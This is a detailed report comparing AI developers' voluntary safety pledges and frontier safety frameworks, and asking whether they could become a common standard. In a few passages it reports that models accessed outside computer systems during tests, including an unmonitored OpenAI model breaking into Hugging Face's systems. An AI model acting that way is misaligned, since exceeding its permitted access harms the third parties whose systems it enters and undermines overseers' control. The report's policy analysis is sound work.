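# Whether AI companies' voluntary safety commitments can become a common standard

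## What AI companies have promised, and what a common standard would mean

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have made a series of public promises about safety. Most are voluntary commitments, which no law requires a company to make or keep. They concern frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of general ability at the time. They cover such things as which dangerous abilities a company will look for, how it will guard a model against theft, and when it will hold it back from release. Companies, governments and researchers disagree about whether these promises can become one standard for all developers and who should write it.

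AI companies have made safety promises in joint pledges and in their own frontier safety frameworks. A joint pledge is a short text that several companies sign, usually at a government's invitation, and it applies equally to all of them. A frontier safety framework is a policy that a single company writes for itself, setting out how it will test its strongest models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. Frameworks are longer and more technical than pledges, and no two are the same. The two kinds of promise have developed together. In the pledge made in Seoul in 2024, the companies' central promise was that each would publish a framework.

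### How a frontier safety framework works

Most frameworks follow four steps: name a risk, set a threshold, test the model, and respond to the results. Biological weapons are a good example because almost every company covers them.

The developer begins with the risk and how a model could lead to it. Here the usual worry is that a model would guide someone with little training through laboratory work that otherwise takes an expert. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025), a comparison by the research non-profit METR, lists two other risks common across frameworks: automated cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI development by doing research at the level of a human expert.

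The framework then sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as blocking harmful requests. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set one such threshold in the May 2025 version of its policy. A model would cross it if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The test is how much more people can do with the model than without it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, makes this comparison against the tools that a novice could have used in 2021.

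The developer then tests the model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, checked how well it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public biology benchmark. Results like these depend on how hard testers try to bring out a model's full ability, for example with tools or extra training. This effort is called elicitation, and too little of it can make a dangerous model look harmless.

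The last step is the response, which METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) illustrates with bioweapons. A developer whose model could help to make such a weapon needs to prevent users from getting that help and thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. If it cannot prevent the misuse, it should not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it cannot prevent the theft, it should secure the weights as well as it can and build no more models with that ability until its security improves. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development.

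Committing in advance is meant to make a company decide how it would handle a dangerous ability before it has a model with that ability, and so before it has a product to lose.

### The promises so far

The first large joint pledge came on 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House text, which an online archive of AI policy documents reproduces as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), contains eight promises:

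1. to test systems before release, partly with independent experts;
2. to share information on managing risks with other companies, governments, civil society and academia;
3. to invest in security that protects unreleased model weights;
4. to make it easy for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities;
5. to develop ways, such as watermarks, of telling users that AI made a piece of content;
6. to report publicly what systems can and cannot do, and what they are suitable for;
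7. to give priority to research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
8. to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

A second wave of eight companies joined in September 2023. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple was the only company in the third wave, in July 2024.

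The eight promises are broad, and the one about testing does not stop a company from releasing a model that does badly in the tests. Anthropic pointed to this gap when it published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) promised not to deploy its more dangerous future models if they showed a meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse when world-class experts attacked them. It contrasted this with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming", which means testing a model through such attacks.

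That first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic based loosely on the US government's levels for handling dangerous pathogens. A chess program belonged to level 1. Anthropic placed its own models of the time at level 2, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but give users nothing that a search engine would not. Level 3 covered models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some low-level ability to act on their own. Anthropic had not yet defined level 4, but promised to write the safeguards for it before any model reached level 3. If its models became too capable for its safeguards, the company would have to pause training stronger ones. The policy dealt only with catastrophes, such as those causing "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage".

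Anthropic credited the idea to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR. A week after Anthropic's policy appeared, that team published a general account of what such a policy needs. It listed five components: limits (which observations would make it unsafe to continue), protections, evaluation, response, and accountability (so that outsiders can tell whether the company is doing what it promised).

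Both organisations were already thinking about a common standard. Anthropic hoped that if other frontier developers adopted similar policies, competition would push them to solve safety problems, since solving those problems would allow a company to build its next model. METR saw the policies as a trial run in which several developers would adopt them, outsiders would compare and criticise them, and regulators could then draw on practices that companies had tried. METR also wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It revised that passage in October 2023, after readers worried that people would treat the policies as a substitute for regulation.

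Anthropic warned at the start that it would have to revise its policy quickly, and it has. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, five of them in the 3.0 series that began in February 2026. Anyone writing a common standard has to account for policies that change this often.

Governments took up the idea within weeks. Ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies and issued a guide, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), to help people read and compare them. The guide describes nine processes. The first, "responsible capability scaling", is in substance the Anthropic and METR approach under a more neutral name. Six others match promises from the White House list, and two are new (monitoring for misuse, and checks on training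 data). The government said that it was mandating nothing. In its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic wrote that it would like to see all frontier developers adopt such policies.

Six months later many of them agreed to. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, with sixteen signatories from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company undertook to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. In it the company must:

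- set the thresholds beyond which it would regard a risk as intolerable, and explain how it chose them;
- describe the safeguards that will keep risk below those thresholds;
- lay down what it will do if a model reaches one.

The signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard is good enough. They also restated the eight White House promises.

Other clauses give companies more discretion. Companies must be transparent with the public, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They must explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess their models and their compliance. The most important clause for a common standard is a note at the end, which allows a company to define its thresholds by a model's abilities, by estimates of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use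 the model. The note requires only that it be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, so two companies can both satisfy it and still publish thresholds that nobody could compare.

Nvidia, the American developer Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI signed in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published frameworks. The table is based on METR's comparison and its index page, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which shows the position in 2025. Some of the missing companies may have published frameworks since.

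| Position in 2025 | Seoul signatories (* joined in February 2025) |
|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic*, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia*, OpenAI, xAI |
| A different kind of document | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a safety framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI*, Inflection AI, MiniMax*, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

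None of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI) was among the twelve.

Two more joint pledges followed in late 2026. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("the 2026 accord"). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary text on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) gives a less favorable summary: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

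The ten Dumfries House Principles followed on 4 December. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held with AI leaders in Scotland in September. They require that AI be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that humans always remain in control, according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). The Ditchley Foundation, the British charity that ran the discussions, says the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

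It is not entirely clear who has signed the Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon as participants but lists no signatories. Citing the BBC, LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories, and adds that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

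### Four degrees of harmonisation

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said the Seoul commitments set "a precedent for global standards on AI safety". People can mean very different things by "global standards". Commitments can be harmonised, or made alike, to any of four degrees.

1. Common vocabulary. Companies use the same terms in the same sense. At present they often do not. OpenAI and Microsoft both have a level of biological risk named "High". At Microsoft a model can reach it by giving an expert meaningful help towards a novel weapon, whereas OpenAI's definition concerns novices and known weapons.

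2. Common thresholds and tests. Companies draw the line at the same level of ability and measure it in the same way, so that a given model would get the same verdict whoever tested it. The UK government offered a good criterion in 2023: a threshold should rest on observations so specific that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met it. The same paper concedes that the science of testing is too young for such observations to catch every risk reliably.

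3. Common required responses. Crossing the line triggers the same minimum safeguards at every company and, if those fail, the same halt. This is a separate matter from thresholds. Two companies could agree exactly on when a model becomes dangerous, after which one restricts it to vetted customers and the other shelves it.

4. Common enforcement. Somebody outside the company checks whether it has done what it promised and can penalise it if it has not. That could be a regulator, or it could be a self-regulatory body, an organisation that an industry runs to set and enforce rules for its own members.

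The joint pledges rank low on this scale. The White House commitments of 2023 contain no thresholds. The Seoul commitments gave companies a shared outline for their frameworks and left each company to fill it in. A White House task force has set the first deadlines under the 2026 accord, for December 2026 and January 2027, but LaCasse reports that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them.

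The degrees don't have to come in order, either. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage that METR reproduces, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and to describe in it whatever thresholds they use. These developers therefore have a legal duty to keep promises whose content they largely choose. This is a step towards the fourth degree with little of the second or third, and it means that having a framework is no longer voluntary for some developers.

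The statements that accompanied the Seoul announcement already differed on what should follow from the commitments. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Tom Lue of Google DeepMind expected the commitments to establish best practices among leading developers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. Yi Zeng, who directs a centre for long-term AI in China, wanted thresholds to be "interoperable" between companies and countries. Anna Makanju of OpenAI welcomed the emphasis on refining approaches as the science develops.

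Three main views have since emerged. Some people think the companies should write the common standard themselves, because they know the models best and can agree on rules sooner than a legislature can. Others think it must be set by law, because a company can rewrite or drop its own promise when keeping it becomes expensive. A third group wants no single standard yet, because the safety tests are immature and writing them into rules now could commit every developer to the same mistakes.

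## How the companies' policies differ

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written the most detailed frontier safety frameworks. All three frameworks follow the same four steps, but they differ in which risks have thresholds, and even more in how firmly each company has promised to act when a model crosses one.

The companies often rewrite these policies, so any comparison has to start with dates. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still listed as current by Anthropic on 2 December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, from April 2026. OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fits the systems the company is building, according to Constantin (2026),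 in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI still used the framework's thresholds in September to classify a new model, GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It overlaps with the first but defines some things differently.

### Which risks have a threshold

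All three companies set thresholds for biological weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI also makes cyberattacks one of its three main categories, and Google DeepMind has a threshold for them, but Anthropic does not. Anthropic's table of thresholds has four rows: two on chemical and biological weapons, one on misaligned systems (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and one on automated research. Anthropic says that the policy is only one part of its approach to safety and that its usage rules deal with other concerns. But the first model that OpenAI placed at its top level, "Critical", got there because of its cyber abilities, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Those abilities would not have met any threshold in Anthropic's policy if Anthropic had built the same model.

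The policies also differ on manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has one. OpenAI does cover manipulation in its Governance Framework, but it calls its approach exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release will work better than testing before it. Two companies now give nuclear weapons lower priority. Anthropic's 2025 threshold for help to novices included nuclear and radiological weapons, but the current one covers only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI keeps nuclear and radiological risks in a "research" category, which has no threshold.

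How bad a disaster must be to count also differs by orders of magnitude between companies, and even between two OpenAI documents. Anthropic now uses "catastrophic" for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions, which is close to the definition in Anthropic's first policy. OpenAI's Governance Framework includes single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost $1 billion.

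### How the thresholds are worded

Most thresholds concern the extra help that a model gives, but the companies differ on who receives that help and what baseline they compare it with. For known biological weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic both consider a novice with some technical training. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic considers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and asks whether the model could replace one of the few hundred specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. Its baseline for this threshold is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, whereas OpenAI's baseline for novices is 2021. A model meets OpenAI's equivalent threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or completes the whole process without human help.

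Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version, a model reached the biology threshold if it helped people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. A laboratory trial can measure how much a model helps a novice, but expected harm also depends on how many people would try to cause harm and how many of them would get caught, so the threshold is hard to test. In April 2026 the company added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, counts these among the update's main improvements.

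The thresholds for automated AI research are the easiest to compare because two of the companies use numbers. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

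OpenAI sets its Critical level at a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months, meaning that an improvement that took a full model generation in 2024 would arrive in a fifth of the time. A "superhuman research-scientist agent" would also count. OpenAI measures against 2024, while Anthropic measures against the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI. Even so, a company whose research had sped up threefold could well be above Anthropic's threshold and below OpenAI's.

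Anthropic has revised this threshold twice in 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision clarified that a model has not crossed the threshold if AI merely keeps progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

None of the three companies relies on test scores alone to judge how dangerous a model is. Anthropic dropped its pre-specified tests in 2024 and now writes that it cannot say in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a line. OpenAI sets scores in advance but uses them only as a first screen before making "a holistic judgment". Google DeepMind likewise starts with early-warning tests, then assesses more broadly whether the risk is acceptable.

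### When testing happens, and whether internal use counts

OpenAI tests models during development and before deployment. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing its safeguards and the dangers of its models. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. Google DeepMind promises to look for dangerous abilities throughout a model's life.

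A company can use a model for its own research long before releasing it, and all three policies have gaps in covering this internal use. Anthropic must publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of determining that it poses significantly greater risks than earlier models, but only if the risks come from misalignment or automated research. If Anthropic had an internal model that was unusually good at biology, that alone would not oblige it to tell anyone. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches its "High" level in cybersecurity. For a model at the same level in biology, it requires safeguards against misuse, but only before external release. In 2025, Google DeepMind extended its reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced abilities in AI research.

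OpenAI's practice has since moved ahead of its written policy. In the summer of 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin reports that OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains its strongest models by reinforcement learning (trial and reward), which adds about 20% to the computing required. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training run on a frontier model. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into rules. If the rewritten policy includes this requirement, OpenAI will have a checkpoint much earlier in a model's development than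 the other two companies.

### What a company must do when a model crosses a line

OpenAI's policy reads most like a set of rules. A model at the High level needs strong security during development and "robust and effective safeguards" before release. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

Anthropic used to have rules of this kind. Since February 2026 it has split its table into two columns, one for what it plans to do itself and one for what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry column is more demanding. Anthropic recommends there, for example, that developers make "a strong argument" that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. But it writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its plans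 for itself include keeping its protections at least as strong as they are now. It expects to meet the industry standard for known biological weapons, but does not guarantee that it will.

Before the external launch of a model that reaches a relevant threshold, Google DeepMind requires a safety case, which is a documented argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. This resembles Anthropic's "strong argument", except that Google DeepMind presents it as a condition of its own launches.

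Anthropic bases its recommendations for preventing the theft of model weights on a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research institute. For its two most demanding thresholds, it recommends security roughly at level 4, which RAND designed to withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic promises "moonshot" research projects on security but does not promise to reach level 4 itself. In the meantime, it relies on a standard that, since May 2025, has not covered theft by sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. OpenAI wrote its own High standard for security. Google DeepMind uses numbered levels and added a tougher "Security Level 2+" in April. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, Google DeepMind acknowledges that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts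 them.

The policies differ most on halting development. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is the most direct promise in the three policies, but OpenAI itself writes the standard it must meet to resume development.

OpenAI has already applied the clause. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. The company paused work on the model. By 18 August it had also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning aimed at deployment and put its largest training run on hold. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and OpenAI released the model with stronger protections two days later, 27 days after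 the first warning. The threshold made OpenAI stop, which sceptics of these policies might not have expected, but it left OpenAI to decide on its own when to start again.

Anthropic has a firm duty to delay development in only two situations, both of which depend on what its competitors are doing. In any other case it "would strongly consider pausing". In April 2026 it made explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it likes. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A company may therefore pause even when its written duty is limited, but a common standard can only be built on what companies have bound themselves to do. Google DeepMind's February 2025 policy was looser still, since under it a response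 to a dangerous model might include putting development on hold.

### Who decides, who checks and what the public sees

At all three companies, insiders make the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in Anthropic that appoints some of its directors. The board and the trust must themselves approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, makes recommendations that the company's leadership "can approve or reject", and a board committee oversees the result. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body reviews the safety case. The outside analysis of version 3.1 of the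 company's policy calls its new section on governance "thin".

Anthropic has the most developed rules on outside review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, they see an almost complete Risk Report, and they may publish their disagreements. The trust approves the reviewers. However, Anthropic must hold such a review only when a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version of the report omits so much that a reader could not judge it. The trust can also ask for a review. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

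OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep more discretion over when to involve outsiders. OpenAI's Governance Framework refers to advice from external experts "as available and appropriate", and Google DeepMind involves outsiders "where required or appropriate".

Anthropic also publishes the most. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has more than sixty pages on misalignment alone, and includes notes on unreleased models and a review of the risk assessment by Claude. The company must disclose when it has redacted something, even if it cannot disclose the content. It also publishes a Roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals and not "hard commitments". OpenAI publishes its findings when it releases a model, as it did with Astra. Google DeepMind has published reports under its framework for some models, including Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

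Each company can change its policy without an outsider's consent. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new text, with a record of the changes, by the day it takes effect. That record is useful because small edits can matter. In July, Anthropic stopped promising complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend updates. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its policy in two years, and only version 3.1 appeared without a press release.

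### Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia

METR's *Common Elements* is the best guide to the other large American developers' policies. It records whether each of twelve frameworks contains a given type of clause. All twelve cover accountability and how the company will update its policy, but fewer cover what makes a test's results meaningful.

| Clause, as METR recorded it in 2025 | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon | Nvidia | xAI |
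|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing out a model's full ability in tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| How often to test | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Conditions for halting development | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

A "yes" means only that a policy contains such a clause, and METR's count is out of date. It includes Anthropic among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, based on version 2.2 of its policy, but Anthropic's current conditions are much narrower.

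The five frameworks also differ in kind. In their 2025 versions, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk. Microsoft promised to pause for any risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. Amazon's promise was about deployment. xAI instead set a limit on the finished model, which should answer fewer than one in twenty of a set of restricted requests. This measures how well the safeguards work, so a very dangerous model with good filters would pass. The Seoul commitments permit both approaches, so two compliant policies can differ as much as xAI's and OpenAI's do.

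The main contrasts between the three detailed policies are these:

| | Anthropic (3.4, July 2026) | OpenAI (2, April 2025) | Google DeepMind (3.1, April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main trigger for assessment | A report every 3–6 months, plus major releases | Development and deployment | Checks throughout a model's life |
| Internal use | Public analysis if misalignment or research risks rise significantly | Safeguards at High for cyber; at Critical for everything | Safety case for large-scale use of models with advanced research abilities |
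| Response to a crossed threshold | Company plans, plus recommendations to the industry | Required safeguards | Safety case before external launch |
| Duty to halt development | In two situations that depend on competitors | At Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Possible response (2025 wording) |
| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | Internal governance body |
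| Outside review | Compulsory in narrow circumstances | Where available and appropriate | Where required or appropriate |

### An example: a model that helps novices towards a biological weapon

Suppose a company wants to release a new model next month, but its tests suggest that the model gives people with basic scientific training real help with a known type of biological weapon.

At Anthropic, the model meets the lowest of the four thresholds, for "non-novel" weapons. Anthropic has had the matching protections in place since May 2025 and must keep them at least as strong. They include classifiers (separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and measures against theft. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves the release. Anthropic publishes an analysis of the model's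 risks if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly. Otherwise the public has to wait for the next Risk Report, which might be months away. The finding does not trigger an outside review, because whether one is compulsory depends on the model's skill at AI research.

The public can also follow some of the work on the filters. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to find at least as many serious weaknesses in its chemical and biological filters as all participants in its reward programme combined. The company reported in October 2026 that an automated system had met this goal almost three months early.

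Under OpenAI's policy, the same model reaches the High threshold. A result that only "suggests" danger may be enough, because OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. The company must apply its High security standard during development and have its High safeguards against misuse ready before release. Training and internal use can continue in the meantime. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards for the release, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to publishing its findings with each frontier release.

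Google DeepMind first decides whether the model has reached a threshold. Under the 2025 wording, help to novices counts if it adds to expected harm on a severe scale, so the company must estimate from test results what people would do with the model. If it concludes that the threshold is met, its staff write a safety case, which the internal governance body must approve before broad deployment. In its 2025 framework, the company also aimed to inform government authorities if a model reached a threshold and posed a serious, unmitigated risk. The public would probably learn of the finding from the documents that accompany the launch.

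If the filters work, all three companies release the model and block the dangerous requests, though they differ in how fully they explain their decisions.

If testers keep finding ways around a model's filters, OpenAI's policy bars release until the company has fixed them. Google DeepMind's policy does too, unless its governance body accepts a safety case despite this flaw. Whether Anthropic could release the model is less clear. It has promised filters at least as robust as its first ones, so a serious decline would break that promise. But if the old standard of protection proves too weak for a stronger model, Anthropic's policy does not forbid release outright. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must explain in a Risk Report why the benefits justify the risk, and must acknowledge the risk if they believe it is significant. The public may therefore learn more about a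 dangerous release from Anthropic than from OpenAI, but have less assurance that Anthropic will not make one.

### Which differences are only wording

If all three companies would treat the same model the same way given the same test results, a difference between their policies is one of wording.

The names of the levels would be easy to standardize with a shared glossary, since OpenAI's High and Anthropic's "non-novel" threshold describe nearly the same ability in nearly the same novice. The companies' documents are also similar. Risk Reports, safety cases and OpenAI's reports on capabilities and safeguards all set out what a model can do and why the company thinks its protections are adequate. The companies already borrow from each other. OpenAI credits Anthropic for the idea of its capabilities and safeguards reports, and Meta for informing its criteria for choosing risks.

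Some differences that look like wording are substantive. An attack that killed a few thousand people would clearly meet OpenAI's definition of "severe" harm but might not meet Anthropic's definition of "catastrophic" harm. Both companies set a threshold for dramatically faster AI research, one at double speed and the other at five times. Google DeepMind's policy refers to expected harm, so the company could clear a model that OpenAI would rate High on the same evidence. Anyone drafting common definitions would have to choose among these numbers and concepts, and at least one company would then have to change what it does.

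The remaining differences are substantive. A model with exceptional hacking skills triggers a halt under OpenAI's policy but crosses no threshold under Anthropic's. Whether a model used only inside the company needs safeguards depends on the company and the model's capabilities. Anthropic has the strongest rules on disclosure and outside review, and OpenAI has the strongest written duty to stop, so adopting either policy as the common standard would lose the other's stronger rules. A standard that combined the strictest clauses from all three companies would be tougher than anything a company has agreed to so far, while one that kept only what all three share would contain no firm duty to halt.

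## The case for a standard written by the companies

Several companies and the Trump administration would let developers settle these differences among themselves. They argue that developers understand the technology best, can change rules faster than a legislature, and would all suffer if any one of them caused a disaster.

AI companies have much of the information that a rule-writer needs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper that argues for outside checks, accepts that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. But developers can misjudge their own models, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in.

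The 2026 accord illustrates the argument about speed. In the summer of 2026, several models got into outside computer systems during tests. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed such incidents, and Anthropic was still reporting new ones in September. On 29 September, these three companies and three others signed the accord, which says companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this clause to the disclosures. Legislatures rarely respond to a problem within weeks. However, the companies agreed only on a goal, which is much easier than agreeing on a test for it or a penalty for missing it.

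Some invented numbers illustrate the argument from shared interest. Suppose a disaster at any of six companies would cost each of them $50 billion in lost customers and new restrictions. A safeguard costs a company $1 billion and lowers the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. A company that adopts it alone spends $1 billion to save an expected $0.5 billion (1% of $50 billion). If all six adopt it, the chance falls by six points, and each company saves an expected $3 billion for its $1 billion. All six are better off with a common rule, even if they care only about profit.

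The rule needs policing because, on the same numbers, a company that skips the safeguard while the other five pay for it gains $2.5 billion at no cost, compared with the $2 billion it would clear by complying.

The companies have a great deal to lose. According to Basu, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion in its leaked share prospectus and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI said it would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", while reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. With this much money at stake, the companies have reason to avoid a disaster but also to keep releasing better models.

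### What the 2026 accord contains

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because the accord covers today's frontier models as well as any future system smarter than all humans. On the day of the signing, President Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks point out in *AISN #83* (2026) that the accord uses the new term for AI in general.

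The text fills a single page, with a second page for signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, as well as unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems they reveal.
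3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these groups and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but committed to them either way. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no new regulatory requirements.

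The accord's main advance over the White House commitments of 2023 is that auditors report to a committee of the board, so managers cannot simply keep a warning to themselves. In the 2023 commitments, companies promised to test their models and to publish reports on significant new ones, but gave their boards no role in checking the results. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee might have acted on those warnings, although its members would still have come from OpenAI's own board.

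The accord does much less to make the companies' policies alike. For example, OpenAI's policy has a threshold for hacking skills and Anthropic's does not. Both companies must now monitor for such skills, but the accord sets no level at which they become unacceptable, so both could keep their present rules and pass an audit. The auditor checks whether a company's controls work, not whether they are strict enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a more demanding audit, in which outsiders would also evaluate a company's systems and practices against relevant standards. The companies would first have to write those standards at their regular meetings.

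*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) discusses a voluntary document that the White House and some leading AI companies released, but calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is unclear whether this is another name for the accord or a separate document that followed it two weeks later.

### A substitute for law, or a first step

People who support the accord disagree about what should come after it. The administration's policy is self-regulation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump likened the accord to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility"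 for safety. Basu reads Sacks as treating the job as done.

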